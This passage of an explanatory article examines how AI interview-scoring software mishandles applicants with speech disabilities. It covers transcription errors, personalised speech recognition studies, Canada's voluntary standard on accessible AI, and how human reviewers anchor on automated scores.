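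The recogniser's confidence estimates could help to identify bad transcripts, and HireVue already withholds scores when confidence is extremely low. However, these estimates are not always reliable. In an example from *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025), the software transcribed "trading" as "trained" with a confidence of 0.96. It gave a lower confidence to the previous word, "Apple", which was correct.

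Asking a language model to correct a transcript can add errors. When Hernandez and colleagues had a model correct every transcript in a collection of mild to moderate dysarthric speech, the word error rate rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. Giving the model the recogniser's confidence score for each word prevented this increase, but only lowered the rate to 10.6%. A vendor would do better to flag a doubtful transcript for a person to review than to score a corrected version that nobody has checked.

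Withholding a score helps only if something useful happens next. Alsayed points out that withholding a score isn't the same as human oversight and might just move the uncertainty elsewhere. If reviewing an application takes two weeks and the employer fills its interview slots in one, the applicant has in effect been rejected. Employers should record how often they withhold scores and what happens to those applicants.

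### Speech recognition trained on one voice

People who know someone with dysarthria often understand them well because they are used to the person's voice. Speech recognition can also be adapted to one person's voice. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, recorded 765 samples of himself reading aloud in Portuguese, totalling 3 hours and 22 minutes. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Condado and Lobo used the recordings to adapt two versions of Whisper.

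They tested the result on 100 new sentences, which Lobo wrote without seeing the training material. The larger model's word error rate fell from 30% to 12%, and the smaller one's from 49% to 17%. On the rough assumption that errors are independent, the larger model's chance of transcribing a three-word phrase correctly rises from about 34% to 67%.

*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) needed much less audio. Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud while a hearing partner corrected the captions. The system then generated short sentences containing the words it had got wrong, and the speakers recorded them to retrain the model. After four rounds, each person had recorded about five minutes of extra speech. The word error rate fell for all 12, and the median dropped from 49.5% to 34.5%, which still left about a third of the words wrong. A larger model would probably do better,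 since the study used one of the smallest versions of Whisper so that it could be retrained in under a minute.

Five minutes of audio also takes more work than its length suggests. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, the hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or queries, and some speakers found the recording tiring. They were more willing to do it for important conversations such as work meetings. A job interview would presumably qualify, but few applicants would want to repeat the process for every employer.

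Applicants could avoid this if they kept the adapted speech recognition model themselves and employers accepted its output. Condado has built a phone app that recognises his speech and repeats it in a synthetic voice, with an average delay of 1.85 seconds. The recordings stay on equipment he controls, which matters because a voice can reveal a health condition. Applicants could answer interview questions through an app like this, but software that scored tone would be scoring the synthetic voice. Or they could submit the app's transcript with the original recording so that the employer can check it.

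Both studies measured accuracy on people reading aloud, and neither tested job interviews. Condado and Lobo report that the app also works well in ordinary conversation, but they haven't yet compared conversation with reading aloud under controlled conditions.

### Accommodation in practice

An employer may have a legal duty to offer a different format, but the applicant usually has to ask for it, and many don't want to disclose a disability. Applicants also need to know what the software scores, because someone with Parkinson's disease may need no change if the software scores only their words.

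An interview invitation could state in a few lines what the software scores, how long applicants have to respond, what happens if they pause, and whether a person watches the recording. It could also let everyone choose another format without giving a reason, so that nobody has to disclose a disability to get one.

Canada has a national standard that asks for much of this. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) covers AI that makes or assists decisions affecting disabled people, and the agency's announcement, *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, mentions hiring systems. An organisation that follows the standard must:

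- tell people what the AI will decide, what determines the decision, and which proxies its developers used in training;
- let people choose a process without AI, or one in which a person supervises the AI and verifies the decision;
- make the alternative as available, timely, cheap and convenient as the original;
- employ people with the expertise to make fair decisions about disabled people when AI replaces human decision-makers;
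- report the system's performance separately for disabled people;
- avoid using AI to analyse disabled people's emotions.

The standard also explains why better data isn't enough. It uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average. Including disabled people in the training data in proportion to their numbers doesn't prevent this harm, because they are still outliers. The standard therefore requires organisations to get disabled people's informed consent and offer them an equivalent alternative before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions.

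Employers don't know which applicants are disabled, so in practice they would have to offer the choice to everyone and stop analysing anyone's emotions. The reporting requirement is weaker, because a single figure for all disabled people has the same flaw as a single pass rate. The standard is also voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it.

### Human review

A person who reviews an automated score may repeat it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to move towards a number someone has just seen. In an experiment published in 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 proposed about eight.

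A score from interview software looks far more relevant than a dice roll, so a reviewer has more reason to trust it. Suppose a reviewer would have given a deaf applicant's answer a 4, but sees that the software gave it a 2 and moves 40% of the way towards that score. The applicant gets a 3.2 and fails if the cut-off is 3.5, even though the reviewer fully understood the answer.

The reviewer should therefore listen to the recording and write down a rating before seeing the score or the automatic transcript. This takes longer than approving a list, so a busy employer may want to review only the applicants near the cut-off. Applicants with the least accurate transcripts will often score far below it, so the employer should also review a random sample of low-scoring recordings.

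Reviewers can be biased too. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (2022) compared graders from two countries and found systematic differences in how some of them rated the same interviews. If a reviewer dislikes stuttering, seeing the recording first won't help the applicant. A reviewer who reads an accurate, cleaned transcript before watching the video is more likely to judge the answer on its content. Rating the answer again after the video would show the employer how much, if at all, the applicant's manner lowered the rating.
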